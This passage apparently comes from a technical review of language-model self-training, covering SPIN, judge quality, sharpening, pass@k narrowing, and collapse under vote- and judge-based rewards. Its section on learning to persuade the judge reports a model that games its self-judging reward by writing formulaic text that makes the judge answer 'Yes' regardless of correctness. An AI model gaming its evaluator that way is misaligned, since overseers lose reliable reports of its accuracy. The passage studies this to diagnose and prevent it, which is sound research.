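SPIN's plateau is partly due to its settings. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and in the final round they raised β, the penalty for drift, from 0.1 to 5. Both adjustments make the model change less. But the gain had already halved in the second round, before they adjusted either setting, so the settings don't fully explain the slowdown, even if the final round's gain of 0.19 points understates how much the model could still have improved.

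### When successive models answer alike

A preference pair teaches through the difference between its two answers, so a loop should run out of things to teach when that difference disappears. In SPIN, one can derive exactly where this happens. Each pair consists of an answer from a fixed dataset (chosen) and one from the current model (rejected), and the current model is also the reference. The argument has four steps:

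1. At the start of a round, the model in training is identical to the reference, so every pair has a margin m of 0 and a loss of about 0.69.
2. Suppose the model's answers already follow the same distribution as those in the dataset. Then for any pair with margin m, the same two answers are equally likely to occur with their roles swapped, which gives a margin of −m.
3. The average loss over the two pairs is [−ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m)]/2. With m = 1, for example, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and their average is 0.81. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average is never below 0.69.
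4. No change to the model can therefore lower the average loss, and training leaves it where it is.

Chen and colleagues also prove the converse. If the two distributions differ and the network can reproduce the dataset's distribution, then training can still lower the loss for some value of β. Training therefore stops improving the model when it matches the dataset, so the quality of the dataset limits the quality of the model. They describe the dataset as human data, but the dialogues in their experiment came from UltraChat, whose developers generated them with OpenAI's models. The limit in their experiment was therefore the quality of those models' answers.

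Their theory also gives the model that an ideal round would produce:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, a single ideal round reaches the dataset's distribution. With β = 5, the setting in SPIN's last round, it closes only a fifth of the remaining difference in log-probabilities, which makes a small gain likely. With β = 0.1, the setting in the earlier rounds, the formula gives a step ten times too large, so training in those rounds must have stopped well short of the ideal solution.

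The same argument applies only partly to self-reinforcement, where the chosen answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the model before it. Without a filter, this loop also stops if the two models answer in the same way. But SPIN stops when the model matches a fixed set of answers, while two successive models can match each other at any level of accuracy, so self-reinforcement can stop even when both models are bad.

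Nor does anything in an unfiltered loop steer it towards such a point. If the latest model is also the reference, replacing the dataset in Chen and colleagues' derivation with the latest model's answers gives

$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the ideal case, each round repeats the previous change, scaled by 1/β. If the last round doubled the odds of one answer over another, the next round doubles them again when β = 1, multiplies them by about 1.4 when β = 2, and multiplies them by about 1,000 when β = 0.1. Real training makes much smaller changes, but in the same direction, whether the last change improved the model or introduced a flaw.

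The filter breaks the symmetry in step 2. Even if two models answer in exactly the same way, a judge that keeps only pairs in which the first answer is better creates a difference between the chosen and rejected answers. A filtered loop can therefore continue after its models have become alike, as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

### When judging is no better than answering

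The ability of the judge sets a separate limit. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement in a model's answers from filtering alone, before any training:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average quality of the answers, such as their accuracy. The notation f[w_g] stands for f's answers after g has filtered or reweighted them. In self-training, f and g are the same model.

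Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It then judges them, accepting all 40 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 40/70, or 57%, which is a gap of 17 points over the original 40%. If training then works perfectly, the model writes only answers like those it accepted, and its accuracy rises to 57%. Its remaining mistakes are all of a kind that it accepts, so filtering a second time removes nothing and the gap is zero, even though the model is no worse at judging than before.

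A round improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever training fails to carry over from the filtered answers. So improvement depends on answers that vary in quality, a judge with some ability to tell them apart, and training that reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. Song and colleagues warn that a trained model can also score higher than the filtered answers just by learning the format the benchmark expects, which was the only reason for such extra gains in their experiments.

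They measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every judging method, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. One of these was Llama-2 7B, from the same family as the 13-billion-parameter model in self-reinforcement. Tong and colleagues' judge had undergone SFT and compared answers from two different models, so it could still have had a small positive gap. But the result fits the earlier suspicion that their filter mostly removed unusable text rather than wrong solutions.

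The gap also depends on whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict. It was positive for every medium or large model when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, but zero or negative even for some medium-sized models, including Llama-3 8B, when the judge chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect" without reasoning. In self-reinforcement, the judge answers only "yes" or "no", so letting it reason first would be an obvious improvement to try.

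When Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. The number of rounds this took did not depend on the model's capacity. With some ways of judging, though, models with more pretraining had a larger gap relative to their remaining room for improvement. Greater capacity may therefore bring larger gains per round without making the gains last for more rounds.

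A judge that improved along with the model could delay the plateau. Yuan and colleagues report that their judge improved, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs after SFT, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. However, people wrote the answers in those pairs, and a model can get better at ranking people's answers without getting better at finding its own remaining mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

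The gains in Strozzi's loop slowed even though an exact interpreter checked every program, so errors in judging can't explain the slowdown. Even a perfect filter can only select from the programs that the model writes.

### Concentrating on answers the model already favours

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* why training a model on its own output helps, even though it can't create information that the model doesn't contain. They argue that the model holds knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't reliably bring out. Finding the most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

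They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. The rating can be a judge's score or simply the answer's log-probability. One version samples many answers to each question, keeps the highest-rated one and runs SFT on it. Another uses a training objective like the one behind DPO, with the model's own rating r_self as the reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

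If the rating is the log-probability, this raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. Take two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.31. With β = 0.25, they are about 0.88 and 0.12, and as β approaches zero, the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1. This helps when the favoured answer is right, but makes the right answer rarer if it started with the lower probability.

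To test whether a model's more probable answers are more often correct, Huang, Block and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and picked the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Training a model to produce such answers directly also improved accuracy. A model's own probabilities are therefore a useful guide to correctness on many tasks, though not on every question.

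The ceiling is easy to calculate for a simplified majority-vote loop. Suppose that on half the questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other half, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.7. Accuracy starts at 45%. With enough samples, the vote is right on the first half and wrong on the second. Ideal training makes the model give the winning answer every time, so accuracy rises to 50% and stays there.

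| | Right answer, first half | Right answer, second half | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 45% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| After ideal training | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training adds 20 points to overall accuracy through gains on the first half of the questions and removes 15 through losses on the second. The net gain is only five points, and the model can no longer solve any question in the second half, however many attempts it makes. Further rounds change nothing, because every vote is now unanimous. In general, the final accuracy of this ideal loop equals the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is the share of questions on which its most frequent answer was right.

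The example treats each question separately, but training on one question changes the answers to others. In the 2022 experiment with PaLM, self-training also raised majority-vote accuracy, so on some questions the right answer must have replaced a wrong one as the most common. The accuracy of the original vote is therefore a sensible first estimate of how much such training can achieve, though not a strict limit.

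Sharpening by SFT also requires the base model to already give good answers enough probability, a condition Huang, Block and colleagues call coverage. If a good answer has a probability of one in 1,000, a set of 50 samples will contain it only about 5% of the time, so there is usually no good answer for the filter to select. In their theory, reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely answers. Self-reinforcement has no such exploration step, because each model only answers the next batch of questions.

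### Better at one attempt, worse at 64

Strozzi's loop shows this pattern in a real model. The table compares the starting model, already fine-tuned for the task, with the model after two rounds of one of the four runs. "One attempt" means greedy decoding.

| | One attempt | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, before | 25.5% | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier tasks, after | 38.0% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
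| Harder tasks, before | 22.5% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder tasks, after | 33.0% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Self-training made the model's first attempt much better, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. Given 64 attempts, however, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four runs and on both sets of tasks. Going from eight attempts to 64 raised the starting model's score on the easier tasks by 22 points and the trained model's by 8.5, which suggests that the trained model was repeating similar programs.

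The narrowing would have been hard to notice from the training data. The average number of different correct programs the model found per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a developer who monitored only this number would have concluded that the model was becoming more varied, even though the range of test tasks it could solve was shrinking.

Strozzi also describes work by Yue and colleagues, who found the same reversal across several model families in mathematics, code and visual tasks. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. The set of problems they could solve at all shrank as training went on.

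A fall in pass@k does not always mean a loss of ability, though. Blind guessing alone gives a high pass@k on multiple-choice questions, so a model that has stopped guessing and settled on one option will score lower, even if it understands the question better. Pass@k with a large k would therefore be almost useless to developers on a multiple-choice test such as PuzzleBen's. The measure is more informative for Strozzi's programs, because a random program is very unlikely to fit the examples.

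### Which gains are real?

A rise in average accuracy can't show whether a model learned to solve new problems, so many studies now count the individual problems it gains. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show that these counts can easily be wrong. They evaluated Qwen3-8B twice on 60 competition problems from AIME, with 128 attempts per problem each time and no training in between. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation, but it solved seven of those at least once in the second. A common definition would count those seven, 28% of the 25, as an expansion of the model's abilities, even though the model hadn't changed.

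The reason is luck. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has about a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. It then has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts. Failing 128 times therefore doesn't mean that the model can't solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the null, meaning the result for an unchanged model, for every statistic they report. Across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model, the expansion rate averaged 17.6% and ranged from 0% to 36.4%. Three rounds of majority-vote self-training gave rates of 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2% for three random seeds, all within the null range. Requiring two successes instead of one reduced the average null to 5.8%.

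For a better test, they pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked whether each problem's success rate rose by more than chance would explain. An untrained model never passed this test. The table gives the results for three rounds of SFT from a starting accuracy of about 18%. The last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

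| Source of the training answers | Change in accuracy | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, filtered by majority vote (three seeds) | +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points | 2, 1 and 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered by known answers | +1.8 points | 2 |
| A larger model, filtered by known answers (three seeds) | +13.0, +14.7 and +15.8 points | 10, 11 and 8 |

Learning from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, helped with problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, while self-training mostly improved results on problems it already solved sometimes. Filtering with the known answers didn't change this, which again suggests that a better filter isn't enough when the model rarely writes a good solution. For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the results were too uncertain to show which method worked better.

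The comparison also shows that a single run can be unreliable. With the same method and data, majority-vote training raised accuracy with two seeds and lowered it with the third. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, self-training filtered by known answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points. But 106 of those problems went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved, compared with about eight for an untrained model.

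Training can also produce a real gain that doesn't come from what it was meant to teach. For example, Rahman and colleagues improved Qwen models' mathematics by training them on eight science problems. Accuracy on Qwen models alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular self-training signal works.

### Loops that seem to go further

The best counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues. It applies reinforcement learning for thousands of steps to a wide variety of tasks, penalises drift from a reference model, and periodically resets that reference model. According to Strozzi, it raised pass@k at every k and solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. On a graph-colouring task, the trained model also handled sizes that were not in its training data.

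Strozzi objects that a score of zero may only mean that researchers tested too little. In the string tasks, every category on which the starting model scored zero contained only a few tasks, and similar categories with more tasks turned out to be solvable. The objection is fair, and *Phantom Gains* supports it, but it doesn't explain why ProRL improved at every k when Strozzi's own loop got worse at k = 64.

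The gains may level off because training was too short. Strozzi ran two rounds, and Xu and colleagues ran three rounds with about 270 updates in total, so a much longer run might still solve new problems. Reinforcement learning also keeps sampling fresh answers during training and penalises wrong ones, whereas STaR learns only from its successes. Strozzi suggests that using an exact checker without any exploration may itself prevent the model from going further. If so, the plateau would be specific to this kind of loop.

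Preference training can also raise pass@k if the preference pairs come from outside models, as they did for Olmo 3. ProRL had an outside check on its answers. Self-reinforcement has neither once its loop starts, so its gains are more likely to come from making existing abilities reliable than from adding new ones.

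## When does further training make the model worse?

Training past a plateau wastes computation, but a collapse can leave the model worse than it was before self-training. Most of the detailed evidence on collapse comes from reinforcement learning, where the model samples new answers and receives new rewards at every update, often for hundreds of updates. Tong and colleagues ran only two rounds and left open whether further rounds would be stable.

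### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on its own answers. At each update, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem. The researchers trained separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on competition problems from outside those sets.

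With each of the three training sets, self-training at its peak about doubled the base model's accuracy. With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, it matched training with known answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of what training with known answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply, while training with known answers kept improving. Each update used 16 problems, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the end of the first pass, and the collapse wasn't due to repeating questions. The model also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes.

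After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text and then gave 1 as the answer to every problem, much as Rahman and colleagues' model settled on 0. Always giving the same answer raises agreement among the model's answers, but so does solving problems correctly, which seems to be easier early in training. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that repeating one answer becomes relatively easier on hard problems, which would explain why the model got worse sooner on DAPO than on MATH.

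As accuracy fell, the reward and the model's divergence from the base model both jumped, and these warning signs could be detected without labels. But the text before the final answer became close to random, so a developer who monitored only the text's variety would have seen that measure rise.

The same pattern occurs with rewards other than majority votes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell under every reward they compared, whether it was based on agreement or on the model's confidence. They conclude that the timing of the fall depends mainly on whether the starting model's confidence matches its correctness, and much less on engineering choices. They propose using the number of updates before collapse to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. They think agreement-based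 and confidence-based rewards can't support training at large scale but remain useful on small datasets.

### Why more questions can cause collapse

The majority-vote ceiling described earlier treats each question separately, so it predicts a plateau rather than a collapse. A model can collapse into giving the same answer to everything only if training on one question affects the others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this. The mechanism would explain a puzzling result Ding cites from He and colleagues, whose training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

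Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each, + and −. For problem i, let p be the probability of + and z_i its log-odds, so z_i = 0 means 50%. The log-odds have two parts, z_i = u_i + λv. The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems, like a general preference for one answer, and λ is the strength of that shared effect. With a vote among three samples, the average change during training is

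$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems.

1. The first term moves each problem towards its own current majority answer. Each update covers only some of the problems, so this happens more slowly when N is large.
2. The second term moves all problems in the same direction. Every problem contributes to it, so its speed doesn't depend on N.
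3. If half the problems favour + and half favour −, their contributions to the second term cancel. Random sampling soon upsets this balance slightly.
4. The imbalance grows as long as the model is undecided, which here means that the favoured answer has a probability below about 79%. Above that, it shrinks.
5. With more problems, the model stays undecided for longer, and the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows enough, all the problems end up with the same answer.

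In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at roughly N = 2.6/(λ²G) problems, where G is the logarithm of the ratio of F at the 79% point to F at the start. This limit can depend strongly on the model's initial confidence. To take illustrative values, if λ is 0.1 and the favoured answers start at a probability of 62%, G is about 0.51 and the limit is about 500 problems. If they start at 73%, G is about 0.057 and the limit is about 4,500.

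The theory fits several of Shafayat and colleagues' results. Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause a collapse, because the model's answers to nearly every problem soon became unanimous and it had nothing more to learn. Training on easy problems, where the model starts out more confident, was also stable. Ten passes over the 919 older AIME problems did no harm either. This may not be an exception to the theory, because ten passes are only about 570 updates, roughly the point at which accuracy peaked on DAPO, and collapse might have come later.

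Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but when the theory was used to predict from the initial network whether each run would collapse, it was right no more often than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for using a balanced mix of answers didn't protect accuracy, because another shared pattern then took over.

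### Learning to persuade the judge

Self-reinforcement uses a judge instead of a vote, so the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) are closer to it. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and used the same model, with its current parameters, to evaluate each solution. They asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with known answers.

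When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic and repeated the final answer many times. Some contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that made "Yes" more probable, whether or not the solution was right.

Rentschler and Roberts added more judges, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three other models with fixed parameters. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wording that most of the judges accepted. Accuracy also eventually declined with a single fixed judge when that judge was SmolLM3 or Gemma 3. Fixing a judge's parameters isn't enough because its verdict can still change with the model's wording, unlike a fixed pseudo-label.

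A few true answers made a large difference. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so if they used the full set, 1% is about 75 labels. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model on easy arithmetic problems that it could already solve over 90% of the time.

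It's surprising that 1% is enough, since persuasive but wrong solutions can still get a high reward on the other 99% of questions. One possible reason is the logarithm in the reward. Without the true answer, the judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution and 0.90 for another, so their rewards differ by about 0.1. With the true answer, it might give 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, a difference of 6.9. Training depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same question, so one question with a true answer could have about 70 times as much influence as one without. Rentschler and Roberts instead suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. Repeating the experiment with a reward of 1 or 0 would help distinguish between these explanations.

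### Collapse with a correct grader

Models can get worse even when every reward is correct, so bad labels cannot be the whole cause of collapse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to write programs, using a grader that ran each program and rewarded only those that worked. Most runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes rewarded outputs more probable. In one diagnostic run with the 7B model, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates, then fell close to zero by update 200.

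This differs from the collapses under votes and judges, where the reward rose as accuracy fell. Here the reward measures accuracy, so both fell together. Something in the training process must have gone wrong, since the model wasn't exploiting a flaw in the reward and better labels would not have helped.

Lin thinks continued training narrowed the model to a few brittle ways of writing programs. That is plausible, but the main experiments measured only pass@1, not how varied the programs were. Penalizing the model for drifting from a reference model didn't help, though it might be expected to prevent such narrowing. After each of three successive stages of 50 updates, the run without a penalty scored 6%, 75% and 22%, and the run with a strong penalty scored 7%, 10% and 8%.

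Some of the apparent instability may be measurement noise. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and all nine starting scores in that comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, after rounding, so some scores may come from a single problem. The 25% and 81% in the diagnostic run would also fit, as 4 and 13 programs out of 16. The highest of many noisy scores overstates the model's true peak, which makes the later fall look larger. Noise is less likely to explain what happened when Lin restarted training from two points in the diagnostic run. After another 20 updates, the model from update 50 scored 81%, while the one from update 150 scored 0%.

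Lin's larger experiment split training into ten stages of 20 updates. With early stopping, each stage started from the best version in the previous stage and ran for only a few updates beyond the point at which that stage had peaked. These are the final scores for the 7B model:

| Algorithm | Early stopping | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | No | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
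| REINFORCE | Yes | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | No | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping reduces the risk that further training makes the model worse, but doesn't remove it. Under REINFORCE, it almost doubled the final score, though the intervals overlap and there were only three runs. Switching to GRPO without early stopping helped nearly as much. Combining the two gave higher scores than GRPO alone in two of three runs. In the third, the model scored 33% to 34% after each of the two stages before the last, then fell to 0% in the final stage.

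It's also unclear whether any of this training improved the model. On held-out Python problems, Lin reports a score of 25.0% for the untrained 7B model, higher than every average in the table. The 7B model scored 12.3% on that test after five ordinary stages, while an untrained 32B model scored 37.7%. But on another set of Python problems, Lin reports 41.5% after five ordinary stages, ahead of the 32B model's 34.2%. Conclusions about the size of the damage therefore depend heavily on the test. The preprint also seems unfinished, since its references contain placeholders for some authors' names.

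### Losses that the target score hides

A model can also get worse at some things while its score on the target task keeps rising. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on GSM8K and then tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Both repeated SFT and a combination of SFT and DPO significantly reduced accuracy on the algebra problems. According to Lin's summary, repeated training also made the models' outputs less varied.

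Wu and colleagues found that repeated DPO raised the overall algebra score, but the model improved on simpler problems and got worse on harder ones. All three kinds of training widened the differences in accuracy between groups of problems.

Other experiments show similar losses. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models got worse on GSM8K, Strozzi's model solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts, and Xu and colleagues' model no longer reliably solved some problems it had mostly solved before. The problem therefore looks common, though each study measured a different kind of loss.

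Lin also tested the models on other kinds of programming problem, but the results are of limited use. After three ordinary stages, the 7B model scored 45.6% on Python, the target language, and 17.8% on C++. With an early version of Lin's system for managing the stages, it scored lower on Python (32.1%) but higher on C++ (24.3%), although the C++ intervals overlap. Lin doesn't give the untrained 7B model's scores on these tests, so we can't tell how much it got worse. Every model, including the untrained 32B model, scored 0% on problems written in languages other than English, which suggests a fault in that test.

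A useful check on self-reinforcement would be to report accuracy separately for each of PuzzleBen's five kinds of question, and for easy and hard questions within each kind. With only an overall accuracy figure, an improvement on parajumbles could hide a loss on critical reasoning.

### Weighting answers instead of trusting the majority

Shafayat and colleagues' remedies change when training stops, which labels it uses or which problems it includes. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, instead change how much each answer counts. Their method adds three steps to GRPO:

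- Soft weights: every distinct answer serves as a possible pseudo-label, and more frequent answers have more weight.
- A penalty: if no answer appears at least three times in 16 attempts, training makes all 16 responses less probable.
- Question weights: questions on which the base model rarely agreed with itself count for less. These weights stay fixed, so the model can't increase them by becoming more confident.

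Suppose 8 of 16 responses give one answer, 6 give a second and 2 give a third. A majority vote gives the leading answer all the weight. Yu, Su and colleagues instead set the weights with a bell-shaped curve. If the curve peaks at full agreement and has their preferred width of 0.5, the three answers get about 47%, 36% and 17%. A correct answer in second place can therefore still influence training.

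RESTRAIN was compared with ordinary majority-vote rewards and with two of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies, using about 14,000 DAPO problems. OctoThinker is a Llama 3.1 model given extra training on reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, six tests | Qwen3-4B, four mathematics tests | OctoThinker 8B, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 34.3 | 19.2 |
| Majority vote | 42.2 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| Votes from the fixed base model | 43.1 | 40.7 | 32.8 |
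| Easy problems only | 42.8 | 40.4 | – |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 46.1 | 35.8 |
| Known answers | 51.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |

RESTRAIN did much better than the other label-free methods, and it kept improving on MATH-500 after ordinary majority-vote training had collapsed at around 50 updates. But the claim that it nearly matches training on known answers depends on the science tests. On mathematics, the subject used for training, it scored 2.9 points lower than training on known answers with Qwen3-4B.

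The STEM part of MMLU, one of the science tests, is multiple choice, yet OctoThinker scored only 8.6% on it before training. As on PuzzleBen, a score below the guessing rate suggests that many answers were unusable. With Qwen3-4B, RESTRAIN scored 80.9% on the same test, compared with 73.7% for training on known answers. Without the question weights, RESTRAIN's score fell to 63.8%, while its average on mathematics hardly changed. The weights may therefore have affected how the model presents its answers more than how well it reasons.

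The soft weights mattered most for stability. When Yu, Su and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote, training collapsed and the six-test average was 37.5, slightly below the untrained model. Treating all distinct answers equally made training collapse even sooner. The penalty needs careful tuning. A strength of 1 worked best, while 2 and 5 were much worse. Applying the penalty whenever the leading answer had fewer than five votes, or fewer than eight, was also much worse. Developers need some labelled questions to find good settings, even if they don't train on the labels.

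### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | True answers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | How long training lasts | A small validation set | Limits the damage but adds no further improvement |
| Votes from a fixed model | The pseudo-labels | None | Mistakes in the original votes remain |
| Easy problems | The training questions | None, if votes measure difficulty | Leaves out the problems with the most to teach |
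| RESTRAIN | The weight of each answer and question | None in training | Sensitive to its settings |
| True answers for some questions | The reward | 1% to 10% of questions in one test | People must know the answers |

Early stopping is the simplest remedy to add to an existing loop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked also gave close to the best accuracy on the other test sets. A collapse is easy to detect with so few problems, although they are too few to distinguish between two similar versions of a model. Early stopping is also the only remedy in the table that has helped when the grader was correct, since the others address errors in the labels.

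A model can't change its own labels during training if they come from the original model's votes. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this kept training stable and reached about the same accuracy as updating the votes during training. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse over three passes, and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with known answers. They warn that the model could still collapse with longer training. In Yu, Su and colleagues' comparison, both remedies did only slightly better than training on ordinary majority votes and much worse than training on known answers. The results may differ because Shafayat and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had special training in mathematics, while Yu, Su and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a general model.

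RESTRAIN still rewards answers for being frequent, so it may delay collapse without preventing it. In the methods they studied, He and colleagues found that engineering choices didn't determine when collapse came. Training RESTRAIN for several times longer than Yu, Su and colleagues did would better test whether it is an exception.

True answers make shortcuts less rewarding, and TraPO and R-Few use some throughout training. Where true answers are available, using them throughout training seems the best protection against errors in the reward, and a developer can also stop training early. New questions would be safer than reusing the same few, because a model could memorise those.

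### How far the evidence transfers to DPO

The experiments on votes, judges and graders all used reinforcement learning. The evidence on DPO comes mainly from Wu and colleagues' results, the losses in self-rewarding models, and earlier experiments in which repeated DPO on flawed comparisons sometimes made models worse. In these cases the losses were gradual or hidden, and the models did not suddenly begin giving the same answer to every question. The analysis by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding methods like Yuan and colleagues', so its conclusion about scaling doesn't necessarily apply to self-reinforcement.

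There is some protection against self-reinforcement within a round, because the judge marks the pairs before training begins and training can't change those marks. This resembles using votes from a fixed model, which was stable in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. DPO also limits each pair's influence by reducing its weight as the model learns it.

The danger is greater between rounds. Each new model has learned to favour the kind of answer that won the last comparison, and it writes the answers for the next one. If it also becomes the judge, its judgements change along with its answers. Tong and colleagues' criteria mostly concern the text itself, so confident but empty explanations could win more often with each round. This would be a slower version of what happened in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment.

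Tong and colleagues' two successful rounds give little reassurance that further training won't make the model worse, because they involved so few comparisons. One round used at most 12,800 answers, two for each of 6,400 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model had received rewards for more than 200,000 solutions by the time its accuracy peaked on DAPO. The answer counts aren't directly comparable because the training methods differ, but a DPO loop could probably run for many rounds before it put the model under similar pressure.

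A longer test of self-reinforcement should measure, after each round, the share of pairs that the judge accepts and the model's accuracy on a few hundred labelled questions kept out of training. If the judge accepts more pairs while accuracy falls, the model is probably learning to produce bad pairs that the judge accepts, and adding true answers should help. If both fall, the judge is still detecting the decline, and shorter or gentler training is more promising.
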